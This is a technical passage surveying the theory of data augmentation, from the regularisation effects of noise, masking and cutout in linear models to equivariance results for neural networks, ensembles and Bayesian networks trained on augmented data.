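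Because $C$ usually depends on the training inputs, the rescaled examples are not independent. Lin and colleagues therefore replace $C$ with its expected value over the data distribution and bound the resulting error. For masking, this error shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, and in their simulations it was small compared with the bias and variance.

### What strength means for noise, masking and cutout

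The table gives $C$ for three common augmentations. Masking drops each feature with probability $\delta$ and rescales the rest, as dropout does. Cutout blanks $k$ neighbouring features out of $d$, starting at a random place, and multiplies the rest by $d/(d-k)$.

| Augmentation | Augmentation covariance $C$ | How strength enters |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2 I$ | In proportion to $\sigma^2$; the result is ridge regression with $\lambda=n\sigma^2$ |
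| Random masking | $\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac1n\,\mathrm{diag}(X^\top X)$ | Through the odds $\delta/(1-\delta)$: 0.11 at $\delta=0.1$, 1 at 0.5, 9 at 0.9 |
| Cutout | $\frac{d}{d-k}\cdot\frac1n\,M\odot X^\top X$ | Through $k/(d-k)$ on the diagonal, and through the width $k$ off it |

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $M_{ij}=\frac kd-\frac{\min(|i-j|,\,k)}{d-k}$, with distances wrapping around the ends. For a feature paired with itself, this gives a penalty of $k/(d-k)$ times the feature's mean square, the same as masking with $\delta=k/d$. Hiding a quarter of an image with a square therefore gives the same diagonal penalty as masking a quarter of the pixels, one third of each pixel's mean square. Cutout also adds terms for pairs of nearby features, which tend to be hidden or kept together.

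The strength of noise with a given $\sigma^2$ depends on the units of the data. If every pixel value doubles, the same noise has a quarter of its former effect, while masking with a given $\delta$ has the same effect as before. Unlike noise, masking also penalises each feature in proportion to its mean square, so features with larger values get heavier penalties.

Lin and colleagues prove that cutout and masking with $\delta=k/d$ give the same error up to constant factors, for both regression and classification, as long as $k$ is at most of the order of $\sqrt{n/\log d}$. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 numbers each, that is around 80. A cutout square of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours covers 768 numbers, which is well outside the range of the guarantee.

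If the copies do not average to the original, the average copy replaces $X$ in the formula, and the model trains on a different distribution from the one it will be used on. For example, doubling every input halves the trained weights, so a regression model's predictions on unaugmented inputs are half what they should be, but a classifier that uses only the sign of the output still makes the same decisions.

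### A model with two features

A small example has four training inputs $(s,u)$, one for each combination of $s=\pm1$ and $u=\pm1$, with labels $y=s+0.5u$ plus noise of variance 1. The augmentation adds zero-mean noise of variance $t$ to $u$ only. Then $X^\top X=4I$, the only non-zero entry of $C$ is $t$, and the matrix in the closed form is diagonal with entries 4 and $4+4t$. The augmentation therefore leaves the least-squares weight on $s$ unchanged and divides the one on $u$ by $1+t$.

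The least-squares weight on $u$ averages 0.5, the correct value, and label noise gives it a variance of $1/4$. Dividing the weight by $1+t$ divides its variance by $(1+t)^2$ but introduces bias, because it also lowers the average to $0.5/(1+t)$.

| Jitter variance $t$ | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error | Average response to a unit shift in $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
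| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.1 |

In this example, penalising the variance of a model's predictions over jittered copies of one input lowers the variance between models trained on different samples, but it also increases bias. The best strength is the one at which a little more jitter would increase the error from bias by as much as it reduces the error from variance.

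For a true coefficient $b$, a least-squares variance $v$ and a jitter variance $t$, the expected squared error is $(v+b^2t^2)/(1+t)^2$. It is smallest at $t=v/b^2$, which is 1 here. Repeating each input ten times lowers $v$ to 0.025 and the best $t$ to 0.1, so strong jitter suits small datasets. The best $t$ is also lower when the true coefficient is larger. With $b=1$ and four examples, the best $t$ is 0.25, and $t=4$ gives an error of 0.65, compared with 0.25 without augmentation. If $b=0$, the error is $0.25/(1+t)^2$, so more jitter always reduces it.

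The model's response to $u$ keeps falling as $t$ rises, even when the error does not. A model trained at $t=4$ is more nearly invariant to $u$ than one trained at $t=1$, but less accurate. The most accurate model in the table still responds to $u$ with half the true strength. If $u$ has no effect on the label, full invariance is also the most accurate choice.

### More features than examples

An overparameterised linear model can fit the training labels exactly in many ways. Gradient descent from zero weights finds the solution with the smallest norm, and how well that solution predicts depends on the spectrum of the data. It predicts well when a few high-variance directions carry the signal and there is a long tail of low-variance directions where the model can fit label noise with little effect on its predictions.

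Masking damages the spectral structure of the data. Its penalty on each feature is proportional to the feature's mean square, so rescaling by $C^{-1/2}$ gives every feature the same variance. If the features are uncorrelated, the spectrum becomes flat and does not indicate which directions contain the signal. The $n$ training inputs span only an $n$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional feature space, so a minimum-norm fit to flat data recovers on average only a fraction $n/d$ of the squared length of the true weights.

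Lin and colleagues' bound on the squared bias under masking is, up to constant factors,

$$\frac{(\psi n+d)^2}{n^2+(\psi n+d)^2}\quad\text{times the signal variance, with }\psi=\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

With ten examples per feature and $\psi=0.1$, the fraction is about 0.04. With ten features per example, it is at least 0.99 for every masking probability. The variance stays low in both cases, so the error that masking adds to overparameterised regression is almost entirely bias. Cutout has the same error as masking over the range of the guarantee, so it has the same problem.

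The flattening result depends on Lin and colleagues' assumption that features are uncorrelated. Rotating the coordinates can always remove correlations, so they call the assumption harmless. But masking acts on the original coordinates, and a rotation would turn it into a different augmentation. When features are correlated, the rescaling gives the data's correlation matrix, which is far from flat for photographs because neighbouring pixels have similar values. Masking may therefore harm a linear model of real images less than the theorem suggests.

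Classification is more forgiving because only the sign of the output counts. Lin and colleagues train on labels of $\pm1$ with squared loss and assume that a single feature determines the correct class. The error rate then depends on the ratio of two quantities, the fitted weight on the relevant feature ("survival") and the combined size of the weights on all the others ("contamination"), with each weight multiplied by its feature's standard deviation. For Gaussian data the error rate is

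$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{\text{survival}}{\text{contamination}}$$

A ratio of 1 gives a classification error of 25 per cent, and a ratio of 10 gives about 3 per cent. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor makes a regression inaccurate but does not change this ratio. In one result, where the noise variance goes to infinity before the number of examples does, the regression error approaches that of a model that always predicts zero, while the classification error approaches zero.

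This tolerance has limits, because the corresponding result for masking requires many more examples than features. When features far outnumber examples, the paper's formulas put the ratio for uniform masking at about $\sqrt{n/d}$. With 100 features per example that is 0.1, or an error rate of about 47 per cent, barely better than guessing. Lin and colleagues prove that classification can succeed here while regression fails, but only if the augmentation masks the irrelevant features much harder than the relevant one. For 100 features per example, the odds of masking must differ by a factor well above 10 and well below 100. Someone who knew which features were irrelevant would have little need for augmentation to suppress them. Lin and colleagues also simulated uneven masking with 128 features, of which one mattered. With the irrelevant features masked at a fixed 20 per cent, masking the relevant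 one harder raised the bias and left the variance roughly the same, in agreement with the theory.

### Sweeps of strength

Lin and colleagues also varied the strength of Gaussian noise, masking and a rotation of their own design on simulated data with twice as many features as examples. The rotation turns the feature vector, not an image, by a set angle in randomly chosen planes of feature space. Its augmentation covariance is proportional to $\mathrm{Tr}(X^\top X)I-X^\top X$, so unlike masking it perturbs the data less in the directions in which they vary most. The experiments covered regression with label noise of standard deviation 0.5 and classification with 10 per cent of the labels flipped.

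When all the features had equal variance, noise, masking and rotation did about equally well. When each feature had 95 per cent of the variance of the one before, noise and rotation beat masking, with each at its best setting, as expected if masking erases a useful spectrum. In regression, the standard deviation of the noise needed careful tuning between 0 and 1.8. Masking and rotation each performed about the same at every setting, up to a masking probability of 1 and an angle of 90 degrees. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because neither setting depends on the scale of the data. In classification, all three worked well at almost any strength.

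Most experiments with image networks report classification accuracy. If networks behave like these linear models, accuracy could stay the same across a wide range of augmentation strengths even as the function the network computes changes greatly, and the range of equally good strengths might be narrower for a regression task.

### Arbitrarily weak augmentation

The effect of Gaussian noise fades as its strength goes to zero, and the solution approaches the minimum-norm fit. In an overparameterised model, the effect of masking persists as the masking probability goes to zero, and the weights approach the exact fit with the smallest value of $w^\top C_\infty w$, where $C_\infty$ is the augmentation covariance divided by its vanishing strength.

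The simplest case has one training example, $x=(2,1)$ with label 5. The minimum-norm fit is $w=(2,1)$. As masking strength approaches zero, the model instead learns the exact fit that minimises $4w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is $(1.25,\,2.5)$. Each feature then contributes 2.5 to the output, and this equal split makes the output vary least under masking. For the input $(1,0)$, the first model outputs 2 and the second outputs 1.25, even though the masking that causes the difference is almost imperceptible.

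Lin and colleagues checked this with 64 examples, 128 features and a masking probability of 0.01. Stochastic gradient descent approached the masked solution rather than the minimum-norm one, but slowly, and its speed was very sensitive to the learning rate. Someone who stops training early might never see the effect. In principle, though, the type of augmentation can determine which of the equally well-fitting solutions a model learns, even when the augmentation's strength is negligible.

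### A fixed set of copies

The closed form describes augmentation that draws new copies throughout training. Preparing $r$ copies of each example beforehand gives a different result. Lin and colleagues compared the two on simulated regression data with 128 features of equal variance, while increasing the number of training examples.

Least squares without augmentation shows double descent, in which the error rises to a sharp peak when the number of examples equals the number of features, then falls again. At the peak, the model can only just fit every noisy label, and doing so requires extreme weights. With $r$ prepared copies, the peak moved to about $128/r$ examples, where the enlarged training set has 128 rows. For $r=4$, the peak was at 32 real examples, so going from 20 to 32 could increase the error. The peak became lower and narrower as $r$ grew, and almost disappeared beyond eight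 copies. With copies drawn during training, the error fell steadily, with no peak.

A few fixed copies behave like extra data, which can do harm at particular amounts, while many copies behave like a penalty. At least for linear regression, the extra-data and regularisation accounts therefore describe two ends of one scale. Lin and colleagues did not prove where the peaks lie. They found that prepared copies produced a peak in the bias as well as the variance, whereas plain least squares has no bias peak. They suggest that this peak comes from the randomness of the finite set of copies.

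### Symmetry: exact and approximate

In all these results, augmentation lowers variance but adds some bias. Chen and colleagues show that the bias is zero when the data distribution is symmetric under a group of transformations, meaning that a transformed input is exactly as probable as the original and has the same label. A quantity computed from an input can then vary both between orbits, which are the sets of inputs that the transformations map to one another, and within them. Averaging over each orbit removes the variation within orbits without changing the mean. They prove that, in the limit of large samples, the reduction in variance depends on how much the gradient of the loss varies along the orbit, so augmentation does not reduce variance if the gradient is constant there.

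When the symmetry is only approximate, averaging introduces bias. Chen and colleagues relate this bias to a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn the original distribution into the transformed one. Augmentation helps if the variance it removes outweighs the bias it adds.

A simple estimate shows both cases. Suppose we want the average brightness of the left halves of photographs, and we flip each of $n$ photographs with probability $q$. The fitted value is $(1-q)$ times the average of the left halves plus $q$ times the average of the right halves. Let the two halves vary independently with variance 1, and let their true averages differ by $D$. The expected squared error is

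$$\frac{(1-q)^2+q^2}{n}+q^2D^2$$

If $D=0$, flipping half the time halves the error at every sample size. If $D=0.2$, it reduces the error with fewer than 50 photographs and increases it with more. At 50, flipping half the time and never flipping both give an error of 0.02, while flipping a quarter of the time gives 0.015. The best probability of flipping is $1/(2+nD^2)$. For $D=0.2$, this falls to about 0.02 with 1,000 photographs, because a slight asymmetry that does little harm in a small dataset becomes the main source of error in a large one.

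Chen and colleagues average uniformly over the whole group, so their theory has no separate setting for strength, and the choice of group takes its place. Their exact results for regression are for models with more examples than weights. Lin and colleagues find that augmentation with a symmetry group can lead to poor predictions in overparameterised linear regression, where it flattens the spectrum much as masking does. The two results are compatible because exact symmetry removes the bias from a mismatch between original and transformed data, but not the bias from having too few examples to locate the signal. Chen and colleagues also show that, even with exact symmetry and plenty of data, restricting the model to invariant functions can give a more precise estimate than augmenting an unrestricted one.

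### A bound for any model

The results so far assume a particular model. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, derive a bound that applies to any learning algorithm. It limits the generalisation gap, defined here as the expected loss on new, untransformed data minus the training loss on the augmented copies. For $n$ examples and $r$ sampled transformations, the size of the gap is at most

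$$R\left(\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2\,I(z_i;w)}+\frac1{nr}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^r\mathbb{E}\sqrt{2\,I(g_j;w\mid z_i)}\right)$$

$R$ reflects how widely the loss varies, and equals $M/2$ for a loss between 0 and $M$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between the original and augmented data distributions and is zero when they are the same. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. The second term measures how much the trained weights reveal about each training example $z_i$, and the third measures how much they reveal about each sampled transformation $g_j$, given that example.

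Bouyahia and colleagues summarise strength in one number, the group diameter. It is the average distance between an input and its transformed copies, for the input where that average is largest. Augmentations rank differently by diameter than by variance. The two earlier recipes, turning every image by 10 degrees or one in four by 20 degrees, left or right at random, give the rotation angle the same variance. But the average size of the rotation is 10 degrees in the first and 5 in the second, so the first has about twice the diameter. Flipping every image gives zero variance across an image's copies but a larger diameter than any other flip probability.

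The paper proves that the KL in the distribution-shift term is at most a constant times the diameter, if the data density changes smoothly along each orbit and the augmented density never falls below some positive value. The second condition is hard to satisfy for images, because most arrangements of pixels have almost no probability. The third term also has a bound that grows with the diameter, provided that the trained weights depend smoothly on the transformation. The paper gives no such formula for the second term, although the abstract describes the diameter as bounding all three. It proves only that, for symmetric data, averaging over the orbit cannot increase the information that the weights hold about an example, and argues informally that a larger diameter reduces that information more.

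Bouyahia and colleagues conclude from this that moderate strengths strike the best balance, but their own worked example does not support that conclusion. The learner estimates the mean of Gaussian data by averaging examples and adding the average of random jitters. With one-dimensional data of variance 1, 100 examples and ten jitters, the bound rises throughout, from $0.10R$ without augmentation to roughly $0.8R$ at a jitter variance of 1. The information term shrinks, but the other two grow faster. This happens because adding zero-mean jitter to an average only makes it noisier.

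The experiments used convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. At strength $a$, each image was randomly rotated by up to $10a$ degrees and shifted by up to a fraction $a$ of its width and height. At a strength of 0.1, that means a rotation of up to 1 degree and a shift of up to about 3 of the 28 pixels, so the shifts probably matter far more than the rotations. The researchers estimated KL with a classifier trained to tell original from augmented images, and mutual information with a second neural network.

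The bound rose steadily with strength on both datasets, and the measured gap rose similarly. Distribution shift dominated the bound, while the two information terms stayed roughly flat. The paper nevertheless states that moderate augmentation lowers mutual information and tightens the bound, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The tests support the claim that strong augmentation moves the training data away from the test data, but they give little evidence for the regularising effect that is supposed to offset this shift. A small gap also doesn't imply a small error, because a model whose predictions don't depend on its training data has almost no gap but predicts badly.

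### What a linear model cannot show

The constants in the exact formulas are known only in simulated problems, where the researcher chooses the true weights. In the two-feature example, the best jitter depends on the true coefficient, which the model has to estimate. The theory explains why a best strength exists and how it changes with sample size, but it cannot give the best rotation angle for a set of photographs.

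Linear regression is also of limited use for studying gradient noise. When augmentation perturbs the data in every direction, the objective has a single minimum, and training with a small enough learning rate ends there whatever the batch. Lin and colleagues computed 64 gradients per step, varying the split from 64 examples with one augmented copy each to one example with 64 copies, and every split approached the closed-form solution at a similar speed. But a neural network's objective can have many minima, and gradient noise might influence which one training reaches.

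Linear models and neural networks differ most in how much accuracy they must give up to become invariant. A linear image model that is invariant to all circular shifts must give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the image's total brightness. Suppose instead that the label is $|u|$ and the augmentation flips the sign of $u$ at random. A linear model must ignore $u$ to become invariant, but a network with two hidden units can compute $\max(u,0)+\max(-u,0)$, which equals $|u|$, and so be both perfectly invariant and perfectly accurate. For such a network, stronger augmentation need not increase bias.

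## Proofs about neural networks: when augmented training gives exact invariance

A network with two hidden units can compute $|u|$ exactly, but training on flipped copies might not find the weights that do it. Most proofs about what training finds replace stochastic gradient descent with gradient flow, an idealised version with infinitely small steps and the exact gradient of the augmented objective. They also assume that the transformations form a group $G$ and that training draws them uniformly from $G$. For sign flips, the flip probability must be exactly one half.

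### Equivariant weights stay equivariant

In the $|u|$ network, flipping the sign of $u$ swaps the values of the two hidden units, and the output stays the same because it is their equally weighted sum. Weights are equivariant if, in every layer, transforming the input transforms the output correspondingly. A hard-wired network can have only such weights, so it respects the symmetry even before training.

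Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth (2023), in *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks*, compared hard-wired networks with ordinary ones trained on augmented data. Their argument relies on the fact that transforming a network's input has the same effect as keeping the input and transforming the weights. Averaging the loss $L$ over transformed inputs is therefore the same as averaging it over transformed weights:

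$$L_{\text{aug}}(w)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}L(g\cdot w)$$

Here $|G|$ is the number of transformations and $g\cdot w$ is the transformed set of weights. Replacing $w$ with $g\cdot w$ only reorders the terms of the sum, so the augmented objective has the same value at both. Equivariant weights are those that no transformation changes. At such weights, the transformations also leave the gradient unchanged, so gradient flow moves only to other equivariant weights.

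A network with one weight $d$ that computes $f_d(u)=e^{du}$ shows this. Suppose the training set has one example, $u=1$ with label 4. Flipping the sign of $u$ has the same effect as changing $d$ to $-d$, so the only equivariant weight is $d=0$, which gives an output of 1 for every input. If training flips the input with probability $p$, the slope of the squared loss at $d=0$ is $-6(1-2p)$. The slope is $-6$ without augmentation and $-4.8$ at $p=0.1$, so in both cases training moves the weight away from zero. The slope is zero only at $p=0.5$, where a weight that starts at zero stays there.

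The theorem also requires that the loss not change when the prediction and the label are transformed together, and that the activation functions respect the transformations, as they do when they act on each pixel separately and the transformations only move pixels around. It must be possible to sample transformations uniformly from the group, which rules out unlimited shifts. Finally, the architecture must be compatible with the symmetry. Square convolution filters meet this condition for 90-degree rotations, but L-shaped filters do not, because the architecture does not allow the rotated L.

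### Preserved is weaker than reached

Nordenfors and colleagues also prove that, among equivariant weights, augmented and hard-wired training have the same stationary points, where the gradient is zero. But some of these points are stable only for the hard-wired network. In the one-weight example with $p=0.5$, the augmented objective is

$$L_{\text{aug}}(d)=\tfrac12\big(e^{d}-4\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(e^{-d}-4\big)^2$$

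This equals 9 at $d=0$ and falls on both sides to a minimum of 7 at $d\approx\pm1.32$. Gradient flow that starts at $d=0.01$ ends at 1.32, where the output is 3.73 for $u=1$ and 0.27 for $u=-1$. So full augmentation with exact gradients can still produce a model that is far from invariant. This happens because the network is too small to output 4 for both copies, and the loss is lower when it fits one copy closely than when it gives both the same wrong output. A larger network could fit both, but its outputs would only need to agree on the copies it was trained on.

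Conversely, a network can be invariant without having equivariant weights. The function $(du)^2$ ignores the sign of $u$ for every value of $d$, but only $d=0$ is an equivariant weight in this sense. Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026) note in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* that the two properties coincide when a function determines its weights up to symmetries of the network. Results about distance from the equivariant weights can therefore understate how invariant a network is.

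### Adding a penalty that makes them attract

*Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2025) adds a penalty to the augmented objective to make training reach the equivariant weights. The penalty is $\frac{\gamma}{2}$ times the squared distance from the current weights to the nearest equivariant ones. Unlike weight decay, it does not shrink the equivariant part of the weights.

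They prove that, for any starting distance from the equivariant weights, a large enough $\gamma$ makes gradient flow converge to those weights exponentially fast. The penalty must outweigh the most negative curvature of the augmented objective around those weights, by a margin that grows with the starting distance. The proof assumes that the loss is never negative and that its curvature is bounded below and changes at a bounded rate. In the one-weight example, the curvature at $d=0$ is $-4$, and any $\gamma$ above 4 brings the weight to zero from every starting point. With $\gamma=2$, the weight settles at about $\pm1.03$. The model at zero is exactly invariant but fits worse, with a loss of 9 instead of 7.

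Augmentation still matters when the penalty is strong. Without augmentation, the slope at the equivariant weights is generally not zero, so the penalty can bring the weights close to them but not all the way there. In the example, unaugmented training with $\gamma=100$ stops at $d\approx0.06$. Nordenfors and Flinth also show that augmentation can lower the value of $\gamma$ needed, because averaging over the group evens out directions of strong downward curvature.

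Their experiment trained small convolutional networks on MNIST digits, with 90-degree rotations and four penalty strengths from 0.0001 to 100. Each network started from equivariant weights plus random noise, and the researchers repeated every setting 30 times. At the highest strength, the weights stayed near the equivariant ones with or without augmentation. At $\gamma=1$, the unaugmented networks drifted away considerably while the augmented ones stayed close, and at 0.0001 the augmented networks drifted too. The agreement with the theorem is encouraging because training used stochastic gradient descent with random rotations, which the theorem does not cover. But the experiment measured only distances between weights, not whether the penalty improves accuracy.

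### Deep linear networks

Stronger results are possible for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices without activation functions in between. Their output is linear in the input, but a narrow middle layer limits the rank of the matrices' product. The set of functions such a network can compute is then not convex, so training it has some of the difficulty of training a nonlinear network.

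Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, compare full augmentation, hard-wiring and an explicit penalty as ways to make such a network invariant. They use squared loss and assume that the inputs vary in every direction, which requires at least as many examples as input features. The transformations must preserve lengths, as rotations and flips do. Under these conditions, augmentation and hard-wiring have the same stationary points in the space of functions, and all of them are invariant. One is the global minimum and the rest are saddles, where the loss still decreases in some direction. The trap in the one-weight example therefore does not exist for this type of network.

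The explicit penalty is $\lambda\lVert WG\rVert^2$, where $W$ is the product of the weight matrices and $G$ is a matrix for which $WG=0$ exactly when the network is invariant. The best solution changes continuously as $\lambda$ grows and approaches the hard-wired solution as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. This continuity is not obvious, because under a rank limit the best solution could jump from one set of directions to another. The penalty can also add saddle points.

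The two-pixel training set from the kernel derivation, $(3,1)$ with label 4 and $(1,3)$ with label 2, illustrates the path. With this penalty, the best weights satisfy

$$w_1-w_2=\frac{1}{1+2\lambda}$$

The difference is 1 without the penalty, 0.33 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.05 at $\lambda=10$, but never zero at a finite strength. Flipping half the time gave exactly zero, so on this problem full augmentation has the same effect on the difference as an infinitely strong penalty.

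To check the theory, Duan and Montúfar trained a two-layer linear network with five hidden units on 1,000 MNIST digits, reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. They dropped the digit 9, because it becomes a 6 when rotated by 180 degrees, and used all four 90-degree rotations of each remaining image. An invariant linear model must give the same weight to the four pixels that these rotations exchange. The weights in one such group of four converged to nearly the same values. The non-invariant part of the network first grew, then shrank towards zero. When a finite penalty replaced augmentation, the non-invariant part did not vanish.

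Late in training, the augmented and hard-wired networks performed about equally well, and a network trained with a penalty of suitable strength came close. But the augmented network needed four times as many examples and about four times as many parameters as the hard-wired network, which received 49 averaged pixel values instead of 196 separate ones. Duan and Montúfar caution that the equivalence depends on squared loss and linear layers. They also found that more expressive networks had more trouble learning invariance from data.

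### Why an infinite ensemble is exactly equivariant

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that start from different random weights. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves that an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks, trained with full augmentation and squared loss, is exactly equivariant even though its individual members are not. The proof uses the fact that very wide networks behave like kernel models. For an invariant task and a fully connected network, it takes three steps.

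1. The kernel does not change when the same transformation acts on both of its inputs, because the random starting weights favour no orientation.
2. Transforming a test input therefore has the same effect on its similarities to the training examples as applying the reverse transformation to all of those examples. With full augmentation, this only puts the training set in a different order.
3. All copies of an example have the same label, so the reordering does not change the ensemble's prediction.

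The result holds throughout training and for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. A single network has no such guarantee, because augmentation directly constrains only its outputs on the augmented copies of the training data.

In *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024), Nordenfors and Flinth show that an ensemble can be exactly invariant without infinitely wide networks. If the distribution of starting weights is symmetric and the architecture is not biased against the symmetry, training keeps the distribution symmetric. Each network is then, in effect, as likely as its mirror image, and their departures from invariance cancel when the ensemble is averaged. The proof covers stochastic gradient descent with randomly drawn transformations, provided the draws are uniform over the group.

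In the one-weight example, if the starting weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, half the networks end at $d=1.32$ and half at $-1.32$. Each network outputs 3.73 for one copy and 0.27 for the other, and the sign of $d$ determines which copy gets the larger output. The average over networks is therefore 2 for both copies, so the ensemble is exactly invariant although its members are far from invariant. The ensemble is still wrong, because the label is 4, but its squared error is 4, compared with 7 for a single member. A finite ensemble is only approximately invariant. For example, if six of ten networks end on the positive side, the averages are 2.35 and 1.65.

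Gerken and Kessel tested their theorem on the Ising model, a grid of interacting spins whose energy does not change when the grid rotates by 90 degrees. They trained up to 10,000 networks to predict the energy and measured how much the predictions varied across rotations, relative to a typical energy. On inputs unlike the training data, the variation was about 0.8 per cent for large ensembles of wide networks and 82 per cent for individual members. In a second test, they trained networks on pictures of clothing and examined their predictions for handwritten digits. Under 16 rotations, an ensemble of 100 gave the same answer as for the unrotated image 15.2 times on average, compared with 12.8 for single networks.

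Nordenfors and Flinth also tested whether the architectural condition matters by training ensembles of 1,000 small networks on MNIST with 90-degree rotations. On photographs from CIFAR-10, ensembles with symmetric filters kept the same prediction for 3.89 of the four rotations on average, and those with asymmetric filters for 3.66. The asymmetric ensembles were less invariant, as expected, but more invariant than the theory explains. Their weight distribution did not start out symmetric, yet they became more invariant during training. This suggests that training may move weight distributions towards symmetry as well as preserve existing symmetry, though no one has proved this.

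The average prediction of an ensemble trained with augmentation may even equal that of an ensemble whose networks have the symmetry built in. *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) shows this in the infinite-width limit for group-convolutional networks, which extend the symmetry of convolution from shifts to other transformations. An ensemble of 100 networks requires 100 training runs, although Huang and colleagues report that averaging the weights along one run can recover some of the gain.

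### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution over its weights instead of one value for each, and averages its predictions over that distribution. It therefore acts somewhat like an ensemble, but needs only one training run. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) studies networks trained by variational inference, which adjusts the parameters of a simple distribution, such as the means and variances of Gaussians. The objective rewards fitting the data and penalises distance from a prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data.

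They prove that if the prior and the initial distribution are both symmetric, the distribution stays symmetric during training with full augmentation, and the averaged prediction is exactly equivariant. For the one-weight network, a Gaussian centred on zero is symmetric, since $d$ and $-d$ are equally likely. Any nonzero weight drawn from it gives a non-invariant function, but the average of $e^{du}$ over the Gaussian is the same for $u$ and $-u$.

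As with single networks, training preserves symmetry but is not guaranteed to reach it from an asymmetric start. If the objective has a unique best distribution, however, that distribution must be symmetric. The theorem also requires that transformed versions of the distribution stay within the chosen family and that the update rule treats all the weights alike. Plain gradient descent meets the second condition, but AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step, does not. In the experiments, making the distribution symmetric early in training improved invariance under stochastic gradient descent but reduced it under AdamW.

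A program can average over only a finite number of sampled weights, which adds an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples. Dong and colleagues confirmed this rate on FashionMNIST. They then trained on 5,000 of its images in all four 90-degree rotations. Starting from random weights, the network reached 79.0 per cent accuracy, and 92.7 per cent of its predictions agreed with the most common answer across an image's rotations. The best alternative was to train a network a quarter as wide, then fill the full network with rotated copies of its filters. With this expansion at epoch 20, accuracy rose to 80.4 per cent and agreement to 96.6 per cent. The theory covers finite groups and a fixed augmented dataset, not fresh transformations in every pass.

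### How many transformations are enough?

Full augmentation is impractical for large groups. Ten interchangeable inputs, for example, have 3,628,800 orderings. In *Data Augmentation*, Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka ask how well a random subset $S$ of the group can replace the whole. They study models that are weighted sums of fixed functions, and they estimate each weight by an average over the data.

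Two numbers determine the answer. The first, $r$, is the number of independent functions available to the model, and $r_{\text{inv}}$ is the number that remain when the model may use only invariant ones. With $n$ examples and an invariant target, the expected squared error is at most of the order

$$\frac{r_{\text{inv}}}{n}+\frac{r}{n|S|}$$

The first term is the error under full augmentation, and the second is the additional error from using a subset. They are equal when $|S|=r/r_{\text{inv}}$, and adding more transformations beyond that point reduces the error only slightly.

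Take polynomials of degree at most two in ten inputs $x_1,\dots,x_{10}$. There is one constant, ten linear terms and 55 squares and products, so $r=66$. If the order of the inputs does not matter, the only independent choices are the constant, the sum of the inputs, the sum of their squares and the sum of their pairwise products, so $r_{\text{inv}}=4$. The ratio is 16.5. For 1,000 examples, leaving out constant factors, the bound gives:

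| Random orderings used | $r_{\text{inv}}/n$ | $r/(n\lvert S\rvert)$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.066 | 0.070 |
| 17 | 0.004 | 0.0039 | 0.0079 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.0007 | 0.0047 |
| All 3,628,800 | 0.004 | about 0 | 0.004 |

With seventeen orderings, the bound is within a factor of two of the bound for full augmentation. Safely reusing one random subset for every target the model might have to learn takes about $\log r$ times as many orderings, or around 70 in this case. The saving depends on the group being much larger than the ratio. For a linear model of 196 pixels under the four 90-degree rotations, $r_{\text{inv}}$ is 49 and the ratio is 4, the size of the whole group, so a subset saves nothing.

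Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that averaging over a strict subset of a finite group cannot give exact invariance if the model can represent every pattern of variation across the transformations. Suppose the model can respond to one particular ordering of ten distinct numbers and ignore all others. Averaging that response over 17 reorderings gives a function that responds to at most 17 of the 3,628,800 possible orderings, so it is not invariant. The condition on the model is necessary, because a model that is only linear in ten inputs becomes exactly invariant to every reordering after averaging over ten cyclic shifts.

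A model can thus gain nearly all the accuracy that symmetry offers while still being measurably non-invariant, which is evidence against the idea that augmentation helps only by enforcing invariance. The proof covers estimators that are linear in the training labels, for which averaging the data is the same as averaging the fitted function. Deep networks lack this property, so the threshold may not apply to them.

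### Reusing transformations or drawing new ones

Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees*, study training by gradient steps on a non-convex objective. They distinguish one-shot augmentation, which uses a set of transformations fixed before training, from the usual streaming augmentation, which draws new ones at every step. The goal is to reach a point where the gradient of the fully augmented objective is no larger than $\varepsilon$.

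Up to constants, one-shot augmentation needs $\log|G|/\varepsilon^2$ transformations in total, while the standard guarantee for streaming needs $1/\varepsilon^4$. For the orderings of ten inputs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 1,500 against 10,000. But one-shot training computes gradients for all 1,500 transformations at each of about 100 steps, so it needs about 150,000 gradients per training example, compared with 10,000 for streaming. One-shot augmentation therefore saves effort only when valid transformations are hard to find, unlike flips and crops.

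The proof requires the gradients to belong to a well-behaved space of functions with bounded size, an assumption that suits kernel-like models better than deep networks. It also guarantees only a small gradient, which does not show whether the model is invariant. In the one-weight example, the gradient is zero both at $d=0$ and at the minima beside it.

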